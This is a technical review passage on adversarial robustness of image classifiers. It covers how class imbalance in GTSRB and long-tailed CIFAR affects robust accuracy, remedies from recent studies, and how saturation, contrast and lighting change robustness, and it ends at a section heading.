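Class imbalance in the training data affects what a network learns, while imbalance in the test data affects how much each class counts towards the score. GTSRB's training and test sets are both imbalanced.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 images of one sign and 200 of another. A network has 80% robust accuracy on the common sign and 30% on the rare one. It gets 1,660 of the 2,200 images right, so its overall robust accuracy is 75.5%, while the average of the two class accuracies is 55%. If robust accuracy on the rare sign fell to zero, the overall score would drop by less than three points.

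Balanced robust accuracy gives every class equal weight. With *C* classes, *n_c* test images in class *c*, *n* test images in all and robust accuracy *R_c* on class *c*, the two measures are

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{n_c}{n} R_c \qquad\qquad \text{balanced robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} R_c$$

Balanced and overall robust accuracy are equal when all classes have the same number of test images, as in CIFAR-10. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the balanced measure to research on long-tailed robustness and proposes it as the standard measure there. Its drawback is noise, because a class with few test images counts as much as any other. For a class with 200 test images and a score of 30%, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points.

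### How attacks and scarce data combine

A network learns less about a class with few training examples. Ordinary training also minimises the average loss over images, so errors on a common class add more to the total loss than errors on a rare one. If an image is ambiguous, predicting the common class usually lowers the average loss. Attacks make images more ambiguous, so training a network to resist them favours the common class more strongly than ordinary training does.

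*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) analyzes class imbalance in a simple case with two classes. Each image has *n* independent features with variance 1. The features have mean η in the common class and −η in the rare class, and the common class is *r* times as frequent. The attacker can move every feature by ε, which is smaller than η.

The best classifier adds up the features and picks the rare class if the total is below a threshold. For clean accuracy, the best threshold is −ln *r* / (2η). For robust accuracy, it is −ln *r* / (2(η − ε)), which is lower and so favors the common class more. The attack in effect moves the two class means closer together, so the features provide weaker evidence and the frequency of each class matters more.

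Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The rare class's robust error under the two thresholds is then

$$\text{ordinary: } \Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\varepsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right) \qquad \text{robust: } \Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\varepsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

The robust classifier's error on the rare class is larger whenever *r* is greater than 1. With two features, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and a ratio of 5, the formulas give these robust errors:

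| Classifier | Common class | Rare class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean accuracy | 10.1% | 44.5% | 15.8% |
| Best for robust accuracy | 3.3% | 66.7% | 13.8% |

If the classes were the same size, both classifiers would have a robust error of 24.0% on each class. When the common class is five times as large as the rare one, the robust classifier is slightly better overall but much worse on the rare class.

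Cho and colleagues found the same reversal in real networks trained on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks were more robust than ordinary ones overall, but less robust on the rarest class. This test used a perturbation budget of only 2/255. At the usual 8/255, ordinary networks have almost no robustness, and plain adversarial training is hardly better on the rarest class, where its robust accuracy under PGD was 1.0% at an imbalance ratio of 50.

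### Ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied the imbalance ratio directly in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*. They measured clean accuracy, not robust accuracy, so their results show how training for robustness affects how well models recognize unaltered images from rare classes.

Hu and colleagues' theory covers linear classifiers and two classes with normally distributed features. Requiring robustness has two effects. It changes the features the classifier relies on, which usually lowers clean accuracy on both classes even when they are equally common. It also weakens the evidence from the features relative to class frequency, which raises the error on the rare class and lowers it on the common one. They proved that the second effect always widens the accuracy gap when one class is more common than the other. The extra gap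 grows with the ratio of common to rare examples as long as neither class has an error above 50%.

One example has 4 strong features with a mean of 1 and 48 weak features with a mean of 0.5. The attacker can move each feature by 0.75, enough to reverse the weak ones, so the best robust classifier ignores them. When the common class has about 7.4 times as many images as the rare class, replacing the best standard classifier with the best robust one raises the error on unaltered images of the rare class from less than 0.1% to 50%. The error on the common class stays below 0.1%.

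The conclusion depends on how the data are distributed. Hu and colleagues also analysed the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than the normal distribution. With Cauchy data and a large enough ratio, the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one both assign every image to the common class, so robustness doesn't change the gap. If the class means are far enough apart, robustness can even narrow the gap.

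The experiments compared small classifiers trained with and without adversarial examples on two-class datasets built with class ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. Results were averaged over five runs. The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to the common class's lead in clean accuracy. Each range covers six combinations of norm and budget, and a negative number means the change favoured the rare class.

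| Data | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, normally distributed | −2 to 1 | 8 to 33 | 22 to 98 | 27 to 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −3 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 7 |
| ImageNet | About 0 | 2 to 8 | 5 to 31 | 14 to 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (cats and dogs) | −63 to 2 | −1 to 43 | −2 to 6 | −1 to 0 |

MNIST followed the same pattern as the first three rows. As the ratio rose from 1 to 10, clean accuracy on the rarer digit fell from 99% to 97% with ordinary training and from 96% to 88% with one of the stronger forms of adversarial training.

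CIFAR-10 looks like an exception because the ordinary classifier had already failed on its rare class, with 5% clean accuracy at a ratio of 5 and 0% at a ratio of 10, so adversarial training could hardly lower accuracy further. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to extreme values in the data. By their measure, about 52% of CIFAR-10 images were outliers, compared with 13% to 16% of MNIST digits.

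Hu and colleagues also tested whether the classifier was too weak. At a ratio of 10, a deeper network, VGG-11, raised ordinary accuracy on the rare class from 0% to 23%. They consider this gain too small to matter, but it suggests that the weak classifier was at least part of the problem. In another test, they cut the MNIST training set to 53 images of the common digit and 5 of the rare one. Ordinary accuracy on the rare digit fell from 97% to 88% even though the ratio stayed at about 10, so the number of rare images matters as well as the ratio.

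### Long-tailed CIFAR

Most research on this problem uses CIFAR-10-LT, which is CIFAR-10 with images removed from the training set. With *K* for the imbalance ratio and classes numbered from 0 to *C* − 1, class *i* keeps

$$n_i = n_{\max}\,K^{-i/(C-1)}$$

images. At a ratio of 10, the classes shrink steadily from 5,000 images to 500. At a ratio of 100, the smallest has 50. The total also falls, from 50,000 images in the full set to about 20,400 at a ratio of 10 and 12,400 at a ratio of 100. Lower scores at higher ratios therefore reflect less data as well as more imbalance.

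Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, trained a large network, WRN-28-10, at imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 35.1% at a ratio of 10 and 25.2% at a ratio of 100. On the eight rarest classes, it fell from 24.5% to 10.9%. Robust accuracy on the two most common classes must therefore have risen from about 78% to 82%, even though the largest class had the same number of images at both ratios. The network seems to have become more biased towards the common classes as the training data became more uneven.

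Many remedies build on the balanced softmax loss. During training, this loss adds the logarithm of each class's image count to the network's output for that class. Rare classes get a smaller addition, so the network must learn to score them higher itself. The additions are removed at test time, which leaves the network's predictions less biased towards the common classes. AT-BSL, a 2024 method, combines this loss with adversarial training, and four newer methods go beyond this combination.

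**Two-stage equalisation.** Wang and colleagues train with ordinary cross-entropy for 40 epochs (passes through the data), then switch to adversarial training with a new loss. This loss averages over classes instead of images and adds penalties when some classes have much higher losses than others. It therefore gives more weight to any class the network handles badly, even if the class is common.

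At an imbalance ratio of 10, the method reached 30.6% balanced robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.3% for AT-BSL and 24.3% for plain adversarial training. However, Wang and colleagues tested every network after its final epoch. In their runs, AT-BSL's robustness peaked around epoch 25 of 100 and then declined, so some of that lead probably comes from testing AT-BSL past its best point. On DermaMNIST, a naturally imbalanced set of skin images with a ratio of about 59, the lead over AT-BSL was only 0.7 points.

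**Self-distillation.** Cho and colleagues build a balanced training set by repeating images from rare classes and dropping images from common ones. They adversarially train a teacher network on this set. They then train a second network with the same architecture on the full long-tailed data, using the balanced softmax loss and an extra term that pulls this network's outputs on attacked images towards the teacher's outputs on clean ones.

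The choice of epoch matters here too. At a ratio of 50, the method beat RoBal, the best earlier method, by 20.3 points on the rarest class when Cho and colleagues compared the networks after the final epoch. The lead was 3.8 points when they compared each network at its most robust epoch. By the end of training, RoBal had lost about half its robustness on that class, while the new method had lost almost none.

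**Adaptive perturbation.** Zhang and colleagues use a larger attack budget for rare classes during training and a smaller one for common classes. If *K_y* is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class *y*, the budget for class *y* is

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\,\varepsilon$$

where *P*(*y′*) is the share of training images in class *y′*, and α sets how much the budgets differ. The average over all training images stays at ε. With ε = 8/255, a ratio of 50 and the published setting of α = 0.3, the budgets range from 5.6/255 for the most common class to about 12.9/255 for the rarest. The method, RobustLT, also raises all budgets gradually from zero over most of the training run. The test attack still uses 8/255 for every class.

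The larger training budget pushes the decision boundary away from the rare class, which counteracts the shift in the two-class example. When Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to AT-BSL at a ratio of 50, robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes rose from 28.6% to 36.0% with WRN-28-10. With the smaller ResNet-18, it rose only from 31.5% to 32.5%.

**Confusion-based rebalancing.** When an attack succeeds on an image from a rare class, the network often mistakes it for a common class. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses these errors to guide training. Every ten epochs, the method attacks a sample of the training images and records which classes the network confuses. It then gives more weight to classes that do badly. For each class, it also selects up to three other classes that the network often mistakes its attacked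 images for, giving priority to common classes with similar internal features. It adds a penalty unless the network's score for the correct class exceeds the scores for these selected classes by a set margin.

The method, CGRm, also uses RobustLT's class budgets and a balanced softmax loss, so its gains don't all come from the confusion record. In one series of tests, robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes was 16.7% with TRADES alone, 22.3% with the balanced loss but without the confusion-based parts, and 27.1% with the full method. The older correction for class frequency could account for about half the improvement.

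The next table compares each method with plain adversarial training in the same study, using 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10-LT. The two-stage row gives balanced robust accuracy.

| Method | Ratio | Overall, before and after | Rare classes, before and after | Classes counted as rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage equalisation | 10 | 25.7% → 35.2% | 10% → 27% | Rarest one |
| Self-distillation | 50 | 29.3% → 38.9% | 1.0% → 36.9% | Rarest one |
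| Adaptive perturbation | 100 | 25.2% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 13.7% | Rarest eight |
| Confusion-based rebalancing | 50 | 26.3% → 35.3% | 13.2% → 27.9% | Rarest eight |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows, because the imbalance ratios, networks and definitions of rare classes differ. Zhao and colleagues directly compared two of the methods, RobustLT and CGRm, by adding each to the same ResNet at an imbalance ratio of 50. RobustLT reached 30.9% overall and 18.6% on the eight rarest classes, and CGRm scored 4.4 and 9.3 points higher.

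Some of these gains come with lower accuracy on the common classes. In the last row of the table, the overall and rare-class figures imply that robust accuracy on the two most common classes fell from about 79% to 65%. The overall score still rose by nine points because the test set is balanced, so these two classes make up only a fifth of it. If the test set were as uneven as the training data, they would make up about 59% of the images. Assuming accuracy is uniform within each group, the overall score would then have fallen from about 52% to 50%. The same change in the network can therefore produce a large improvement on a balanced test set and a small loss on an imbalanced one.

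### Rare classes and hard classes

A class can have low robust accuracy even with plenty of images. The "cats and dogs" task of Hu and colleagues has equal numbers of cat and dog images. An ordinary classifier recognised 71% of unaltered cat images and 74% of unaltered dog images. After adversarial training with six different settings, accuracy on unaltered cat images ranged from 19% to 69%, and in five of the six it was at least ten points lower than on dogs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to cats being much harder to learn. These are clean accuracies from a two-layer network, so they don't show how large the gap in robustness would be for a modern network.

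The long-tailed experiments support the same conclusion. Cats are the fourth most common class in CIFAR-10-LT, yet Wang and colleagues found that AT-BSL did poorly on them, as it did on the three rarest classes. With their own method, robust accuracy was 23.7% on dogs and 36.3% on ships, although the training set had about twice as many dogs as ships. The figure for ships appears to come from only about 129 images, since the published percentages are consistent with a test set as imbalanced as the training set. Even so, sampling variation is unlikely to explain the whole gap between dogs and ships.

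CIFAR-10-LT normally assigns image counts in CIFAR-10's class order, so aeroplanes and cars have the most images and ships and trucks the fewest. If aeroplanes and cars are easy to defend, part of the 78% robust accuracy on common classes is due to the objects themselves rather than the number of images. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with the class order reversed.

The balanced training set of Cho and colleagues allows a partial check of whether imbalance explains the low robustness of rare classes in CIFAR-100. At an imbalance ratio of 10, plain adversarial training on the long-tailed data gave 17.3% robust accuracy overall and 7.7% on the ten rarest classes. On the balanced set, the figures were 14.9% and 14.1%. The rare classes were almost as robust as the average class once their images appeared equally often, so they do not seem to be especially hard, and most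 of the gap in this case came from imbalance. The balanced set repeated images of rare classes instead of adding new ones, which suggests that how often a class appears in training matters even when the number of different photographs stays the same. Overall robust accuracy fell, perhaps because the balanced set left out many images of common classes.

### Imbalance in traffic-sign results

Some researchers change the class imbalance in traffic-sign data before training. Chen and colleagues added altered copies of images until every GTSRB class had 10,000 training images. This makes 430,000 images across the 43 classes, about eleven times the original training set. A class with 200 photographs would need about 50 versions of each. Wu and colleagues reduced the imbalance in their US sign data by leaving out classes. Other studies train on the original, imbalanced GTSRB data.

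Scores from these set-ups are not comparable. Training on 10,000 images per class probably makes the network more robust on rare signs, as repeating images did on CIFAR-100. It also gives the network many more examples in each epoch, and the copies teach it to handle signs at different angles and positions. If robust accuracy rises, any of these changes could be the cause. The test set is still unbalanced, so the overall score mostly reflects the common signs.

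In Sow and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under AutoAttack was almost 13 points higher on the traffic sign dataset GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, even though GTSRB's class imbalance should make it harder to defend than an evenly divided dataset. If GTSRB had the same number of images split evenly between classes, its lead might well be larger. Imbalance also can't explain why accuracy is so much higher on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, since both have classes of equal size.

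The long-tailed results give only a rough idea of how much robust accuracy GTSRB loses to imbalance. Wang and colleagues used plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18 and got 24.3% balanced robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10. That is about 21 points lower than Sow and colleagues got on the full, balanced CIFAR-10. Not all of this gap can be attributed to imbalance, because the long-tailed set also has less than half as many images and the training recipes differ.

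An uneven test set could raise GTSRB's score, though, if networks do better on the common signs. For example, if half the sign classes made up 80% of the test images, a network with 68% robust accuracy on those classes and 17% on the others would match the overall GTSRB score of 57.8%. Its balanced robust accuracy would be about 42.5%, slightly below the 45.2% on CIFAR-10. The overall GTSRB scores aren't broken down by class, so they can't show whether the lead under AutoAttack would remain if each class counted equally.

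Traffic signs' lead over CIFAR-10 is less doubtful under patch attacks, where uneven test data could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Rao and colleagues found a robust error of 10.6% on traffic signs and 45.1% on CIFAR-10. Under the same assumption about the test images, if every error fell on the rarer half of the sign classes, those classes would have a robust error of 53%. The average across all sign classes, weighted equally, would still be only about 27%, well below the error on CIFAR-10.

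## Brightness, contrast and the distribution of pixel values

Traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs also differ in brightness, contrast and the number of intermediate shades. These properties can affect robustness even when the task stays the same. A person recognises a ship equally well in a photograph and in a high-contrast copy, but networks trained on the copies can be much harder to fool. Ding, Lui and colleagues showed this with a mathematical argument and altered versions of standard datasets in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019).

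### Why robust error can change when clean error doesn't

Changing every image in a dataset by a fixed, invertible rule *T* does not change the lowest possible clean error. Invertible means that each new image comes from only one original. If *h* is the classifier with the lowest possible clean error on the originals, a classifier for the new images can undo *T* and then apply *h*, which gives the same answers.

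Applying an invertible transformation *T* to the images can change robust error, because the attacker alters the image after *T* and the budget applies to the new pixel values. A small alteration to the transformed image may become a large one when *T* is undone.

Ding and colleagues give an example in which each image is a list of *d* values between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly from all such lists. The label depends only on whether the first value is above 1/2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε succeeds only when that value is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε.

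An invertible rule can rearrange these images so that the label depends instead on whether the sum of all the values is above *d*/2. The attacker can now move every value by ε in the same direction, which shifts the sum by *d*ε. For the classifier that makes no clean errors, this gives

$$\text{robust error} \ge 1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

For a 32×32 colour image and a budget of 8/255, the robust error is 6.3% on the first task and at least 91.7% on the second. The second error is in fact very close to 100%, because the sum is typically about 16 from its midpoint and the attacker can move it by 96.

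The bound applies only to the classifier with perfect clean accuracy. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a robust error of 50%. Real images are also far from evenly spread, so the example shows a possible effect but is not evidence that it occurs in real datasets.

### Saturated photographs

To test the idea on real images, Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with different levels of saturation, which here means pushing pixel values towards 0 and 1. At level *p*, a value *x* becomes

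$$\hat{x}^{(p)} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, and lower levels pull values towards mid-grey. As the level rises, values move towards 0 or 1, and at level infinity every value is 0 or 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, level 16 turns the similar greys 120 and 135 into 38 and 217. It also brings bright tones closer together, turning 200 and 240 into 246 and 253.

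Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version, with and without adversarial training, and tested them on images altered in the same way, so there was no distribution shift. They attacked the networks using 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 57% |
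| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 49% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 20% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 3% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.4% |

Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% on the most saturated ones, while the robust network's clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. However, ordinary networks lost almost 15 points of clean accuracy on the most saturated images, so those images had lost useful information. Saturation level 16 is better evidence because ordinary networks still reached 92.9% clean accuracy there, and robust accuracy was already 79.4%.

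A 10-step PGD attack is weak by current standards, so some of these scores may be too high. But robust accuracy of about 80% is attainable on the heavily saturated images. CIFAR-10 stores pixel values as whole numbers, and the two nearest to mid-grey are 127 and 128. Saturation level 8 changes them to about 96 and 159, and every other value ends up further from the middle. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 therefore can't push any of them past the midpoint. A classifier could remove the attack completely by rounding every value to 0 or 255, and then label the resulting two-tone image. Ordinary networks label such images with 80.3% accuracy.

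This would also explain why the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks stayed near 80% from level 4 upwards. They may have learned to use only whether each value was above or below mid-grey, which makes them robust but discards the finer shades that ordinary networks use.

### Blurred digits, clothing outlines and exposure

Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so Ding and colleagues added grey to the digits. They replaced each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours wherever that average was brighter, which puts a soft grey halo around each stroke. They also made a two-tone version by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

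At a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% on the two-tone digits and 95.1% on the originals. It fell to 89.6% on digits smoothed by averaging over 5×5 pixels and to 83.1% with 8×8 averaging. Ordinary networks had between 98.5% and 99.3% clean accuracy on all these versions, so the changes barely made the digits harder to classify.

The difference was even larger in a test that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. Ding and colleagues used a training method by Wong and Kolter that mathematically guarantees an upper limit on robust error. The limit was 3.0% on two-tone digits and 37.7% on the original ones.

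Fashion-MNIST became harder to classify but easier to defend against adversarial attacks when Ding and colleagues reduced its clothing pictures to two-tone outlines with an edge detector. They trained and attacked networks as they had for MNIST.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clothing pictures | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
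| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information, so ordinary networks did worse on them. Adversarially trained networks did better, even on images that nobody had attacked.

Ding and colleagues also changed the exposure of CIFAR-10 images by raising every pixel value to a power γ between 0.6 and 1.4. A γ below 1 brightens an image and a γ above 1 darkens it. The clean accuracy of ordinary networks barely changed, but both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied considerably.

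Exposure can affect robustness by changing the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a dark area, two neighbouring pixels might have values of 40 and 60. Gamma correction with γ = 0.6 changes them to 84 and 107, increasing the difference from 20 to 23. With γ = 1.4 they become 19 and 34, and the difference falls to 15. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 can erase a difference of up to 16, so the attacker can make these two pixels identical only in the darker version. In bright areas the effect is reversed. Two collections of photographs of the same objects could therefore give different robustness scores because the cameras had different settings.

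### Explanations that fall short

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for the effect of saturation. One is that saturation limits the changes an attacker can make, because it moves pixel values towards 0 and 1, the ends of their permitted range. A value at either end can move in only one direction, so in an image with *d* values, the volume of the set of permitted changes can shrink by a factor of up to 2^*d*. Fully saturating the CIFAR-10 images reduced this volume by an average factor of about 2^2988.

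Letting the attacker go outside the valid pixel range made almost no difference, which suggests that the range limit isn't the cause of the advantage. Robust accuracy stayed at 79.4% at level 16 and fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on the fully saturated images. The largest drop was two percentage points, on the two-tone digits. This result follows from the rounding argument, because raising a white pixel above the maximum value doesn't bring it closer to mid-grey.

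The other explanation is that saturation moves the classes further apart. To measure this, Ding and colleagues calculated the average ℓ2 distance from each image to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averaged the smallest tenth of these distances for each class. The result rose steadily with saturation and correlated strongly with robust accuracy.

Correlation wasn't enough, however. They reduced the contrast of the original and two-tone digits until the distance between classes matched that of the blurred digits:

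| Distance between classes | Blurred digits | Original digits, lower contrast | Two-tone digits, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

In each row the distance is the same but robust accuracy differs by 7 to 9 points, so this measure of class separation can't fully explain the difference. The result is weaker evidence about class separation in general, because the measure uses ℓ2 distance while the attack was limited in ℓ∞. In the last row, the two-tone digits have values of about 0.1 and 0.9, so a change of 0.3 still can't move a pixel past the midpoint.

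Ding and colleagues did not reach a definite explanation of their own. The rounding argument applies to the two-tone digits and to CIFAR-10 from level 8 upwards, but not to the gradual changes at lower levels. At level 4, only the values 127 and 128 end up close enough to the middle for the attacker to push them across, yet robust accuracy was just 64.0%.

Part of the difficulty may be in learning robustness from the training images. On the original CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had 90.3% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.2% on test images. At saturation level 16, the figures were 99.9% and 79.4%. Saturation seems to help mainly by making robustness carry over to new images. A network a quarter as wide scored 45.5% on the original test images, so the larger network's size gave it no advantage there.

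Saturation also changes several properties at once, including contrast, the distance between classes and the number of distinct shades. Xiong and colleagues identify this as a general problem, because most studies analyse one property of the data but few properties can change without affecting others.

### Half and double contrast

Pan and Zufelt changed contrast more simply in the study that also varied image size. They halved and doubled the contrast of images from five datasets. They trained a new network for each setting and did not use adversarial training.

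Higher contrast usually made networks more robust. On MNIST, clean accuracy was about 98% at all three contrast settings. With no defence and a perturbation budget of 2/255, the low-contrast network scored 7 to 8 points below the others, and doubling the contrast added 2 to 4 points. Under FGSM at 16/255, the low-contrast network was 33 points behind.

Much of this is probably the budget effect again, since halving the contrast at a fixed ε should reduce robustness about as much as doubling ε. Doubling the contrast of a digit has less effect because most of its pixels are already at or near the ends of the range of pixel values.

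CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks also tended to be more robust with more contrast, but in several tests at 16/255 they did worse on the double-contrast images than on the originals. Doubling the contrast also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.6% to 72.2%, probably because it pushed some pixel values past the ends of the range and lost detail. On ImageNet, undefended networks scored below 5% under attack at every contrast. Higher contrast always helped with TVM smoothing, but with JPEG compression, accuracy under the two iterative attacks, BIM and PGD, was lowest at the original contrast.

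### Digits and objects in the same picture

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both their images and their tasks. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) tried to separate the effects of these differences by using images that were each the average of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. A network could learn to classify either the digit or the object in these images.

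They trained 20 networks of each of three types for every task, using the same 20 sets of starting weights across tasks. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3. With *f*(ε) for accuracy at budget ε, their robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\, f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

This is the average accuracy over the range of budgets, as a share of clean accuracy. A network that lost nothing under attack would score 1. These are the average scores at the end of training:

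| Network | Digits alone | Digits in blends | Objects in blends | Objects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.296 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.255 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.034 |

On the same blended images, networks were about three to seven times as robust at naming the digit as at naming the object. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the task affects robustness. They conclude that the image distribution does too, because digits were much easier to defend alone than in blends.

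However, the loss of contrast, rather than the photographs themselves, could explain nearly all of the drop for digits. Averaging a digit with a photograph halves the digit's contrast, which is like doubling every budget. Assuming accuracy on plain digits would be close to zero at budgets above 0.3, doubling the budgets would halve the scores to 0.286, 0.260 and 0.156, which are almost the same as the measured scores.

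Contrast also complicates the comparison between tasks. Even in a blend, a digit consists of thick, bright strokes, while the features that identify an object may be much fainter, so two tasks on the same image can rely on features with very different contrast. The experiment used only FGSM, on networks with no adversarial training, so it can't show whether robust training would widen or narrow the difference in robustness between the tasks.

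### Are traffic signs like saturated photographs?

Road signs have flat colours and sharp edges, like the saturated photographs and clothing outlines. If sign images also contain few ambiguous shades, this could explain why attacks overturn fewer correct predictions on signs than on CIFAR-10. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed.

Chen, Wu and colleagues come closest to testing whether the distribution of pixel values affects robustness, in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They adversarially trained a network on GTSRB traffic signs with the settings used for the Mądry network on CIFAR-10, then attacked both networks with 40-step PGD at 8/255. The sign network had 94.1% clean accuracy and 74.3% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for the CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded on 21% of the correctly classified signs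 and 48% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

That gap of almost 29 points is much larger than the gap of about 10 points that Sow and colleagues found under PGD. The difference may be partly due to lighting. Chen, Wu and colleagues left out every sign image with an average brightness below 50 out of 255, because they considered very dark images easier to attack. They didn't report results with those images included, and the networks and training recipes in the two studies also differed.

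Another of their experiments counts against the hypothesis in its simplest form. They rounded each colour channel to its lowest or highest value and retrained ordinary networks on the result. Clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10, close to the 80.3% that Ding and colleagues found. On traffic signs it fell from 97.4% to 68.7%. If sign images were already nearly two-tone in each channel, rounding should have reduced accuracy less on signs than on CIFAR-10.

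Uneven lighting could explain this loss. The white and black paint on a shaded sign may both be darker than mid-grey, in which case rounding turns the whole sign black. With eight levels per channel instead of two, clean accuracy on signs was 95.4%, so networks need more than two shades to classify the signs well, but they don't need very fine gradations. Resizing to 32×32 also blends colours along the edges of a sign, which creates intermediate shades similar to the halos on the blurred digits.

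Rounding did not work as a defence either. When the attacker changed the image before the rounding step, robust accuracy fell from 74.3% to 55.3% for adversarially trained sign networks and from 45.5% to 38.3% for CIFAR-10 ones, even after retraining. Many pixel values in the original photographs are close enough to mid-grey for the attacker to push them past it. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, the attacker could change images only after they had been saturated, so their results show that some datasets are easier to defend, but not that a system can protect itself by raising the contrast of its camera images.

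Lighting can also differ between training and use. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) took an adversarially trained MNIST network and changed the black background to dark grey in the test images only, keeping the strokes white. The attack success rate at a budget of 0.3 rose from 9.7% to 99.95%, and it was just as high when they reduced the budget to 0.21 to allow for the lower contrast. Clean accuracy on the altered images was 98.1%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

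Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained a network on German traffic signs, with a budget of 8/255. Attacks succeeded much more often on test signs that differed most from the training images, as measured by the network's internal features. They did not vary the lighting of the signs, so it is unknown whether a change in daylight would have an effect like that of the grey background. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study of traffic-sign recognition, reports that two networks had robustness scores of at least 93.9% for brightness changes alone. Under ℓ∞ attacks, only about half the images were robust for one network and almost none for the other.

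Some researchers even out the lighting before training, as *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) did for GTSRB. The effect on measured robustness depends on whether the attack is applied before or after this correction. Suppose the pixels of a dim sign cover a range of 40 brightness levels, and the correction stretches it to 200. An attack with an ε of 8 levels can remove 16 levels of contrast, which is 40% of the range before the correction but only 8% after it. Two studies could therefore use the same photographs and the same ε but run very different tests.

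None of these studies adversarially trained networks on sign images with altered saturation or lighting. Doing so, and measuring robust accuracy separately for dark, normal and bright signs, would directly test whether signs owe their advantage to flat colours and sharp edges. If they do, saturation should improve robust accuracy less on well-lit signs than it did on CIFAR-10, and dim signs should be the easiest to attack.

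## Class separation, variation within classes and training set size

Traffic signs may also be easier to defend than small photographs because their classes are further apart, or because a network needs fewer examples to learn them robustly. Class separation is the smallest distance between any two images of different classes. When it is more than twice the perturbation budget, a perfectly robust classifier exists. Class separation in the standard datasets is well above this threshold, so low robust accuracy on them is probably due more to the difficulty of learning from limited data than to poor separation.

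### Why separation makes robustness possible

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls data *r*-separated if images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, measured in the norm that limits the attacker. Its ideal classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image.

Now let an attacker move an image *x* of class *y* by at most ε, where ε is less than *r*. The altered image *x′* is still within ε of class *y*. For any other class *j*, the triangle inequality gives

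$$\text{dist}(x', \text{class } j) \ge \text{dist}(x, \text{class } j) - \varepsilon \ge 2r - \varepsilon > \varepsilon$$

Class *y* is therefore still the closest, and the classifier makes no mistakes with or without an attack. But the classifier requires every possible image of every class, and no training set contains them all. The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't show how to learn one.

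### What the measured separations show

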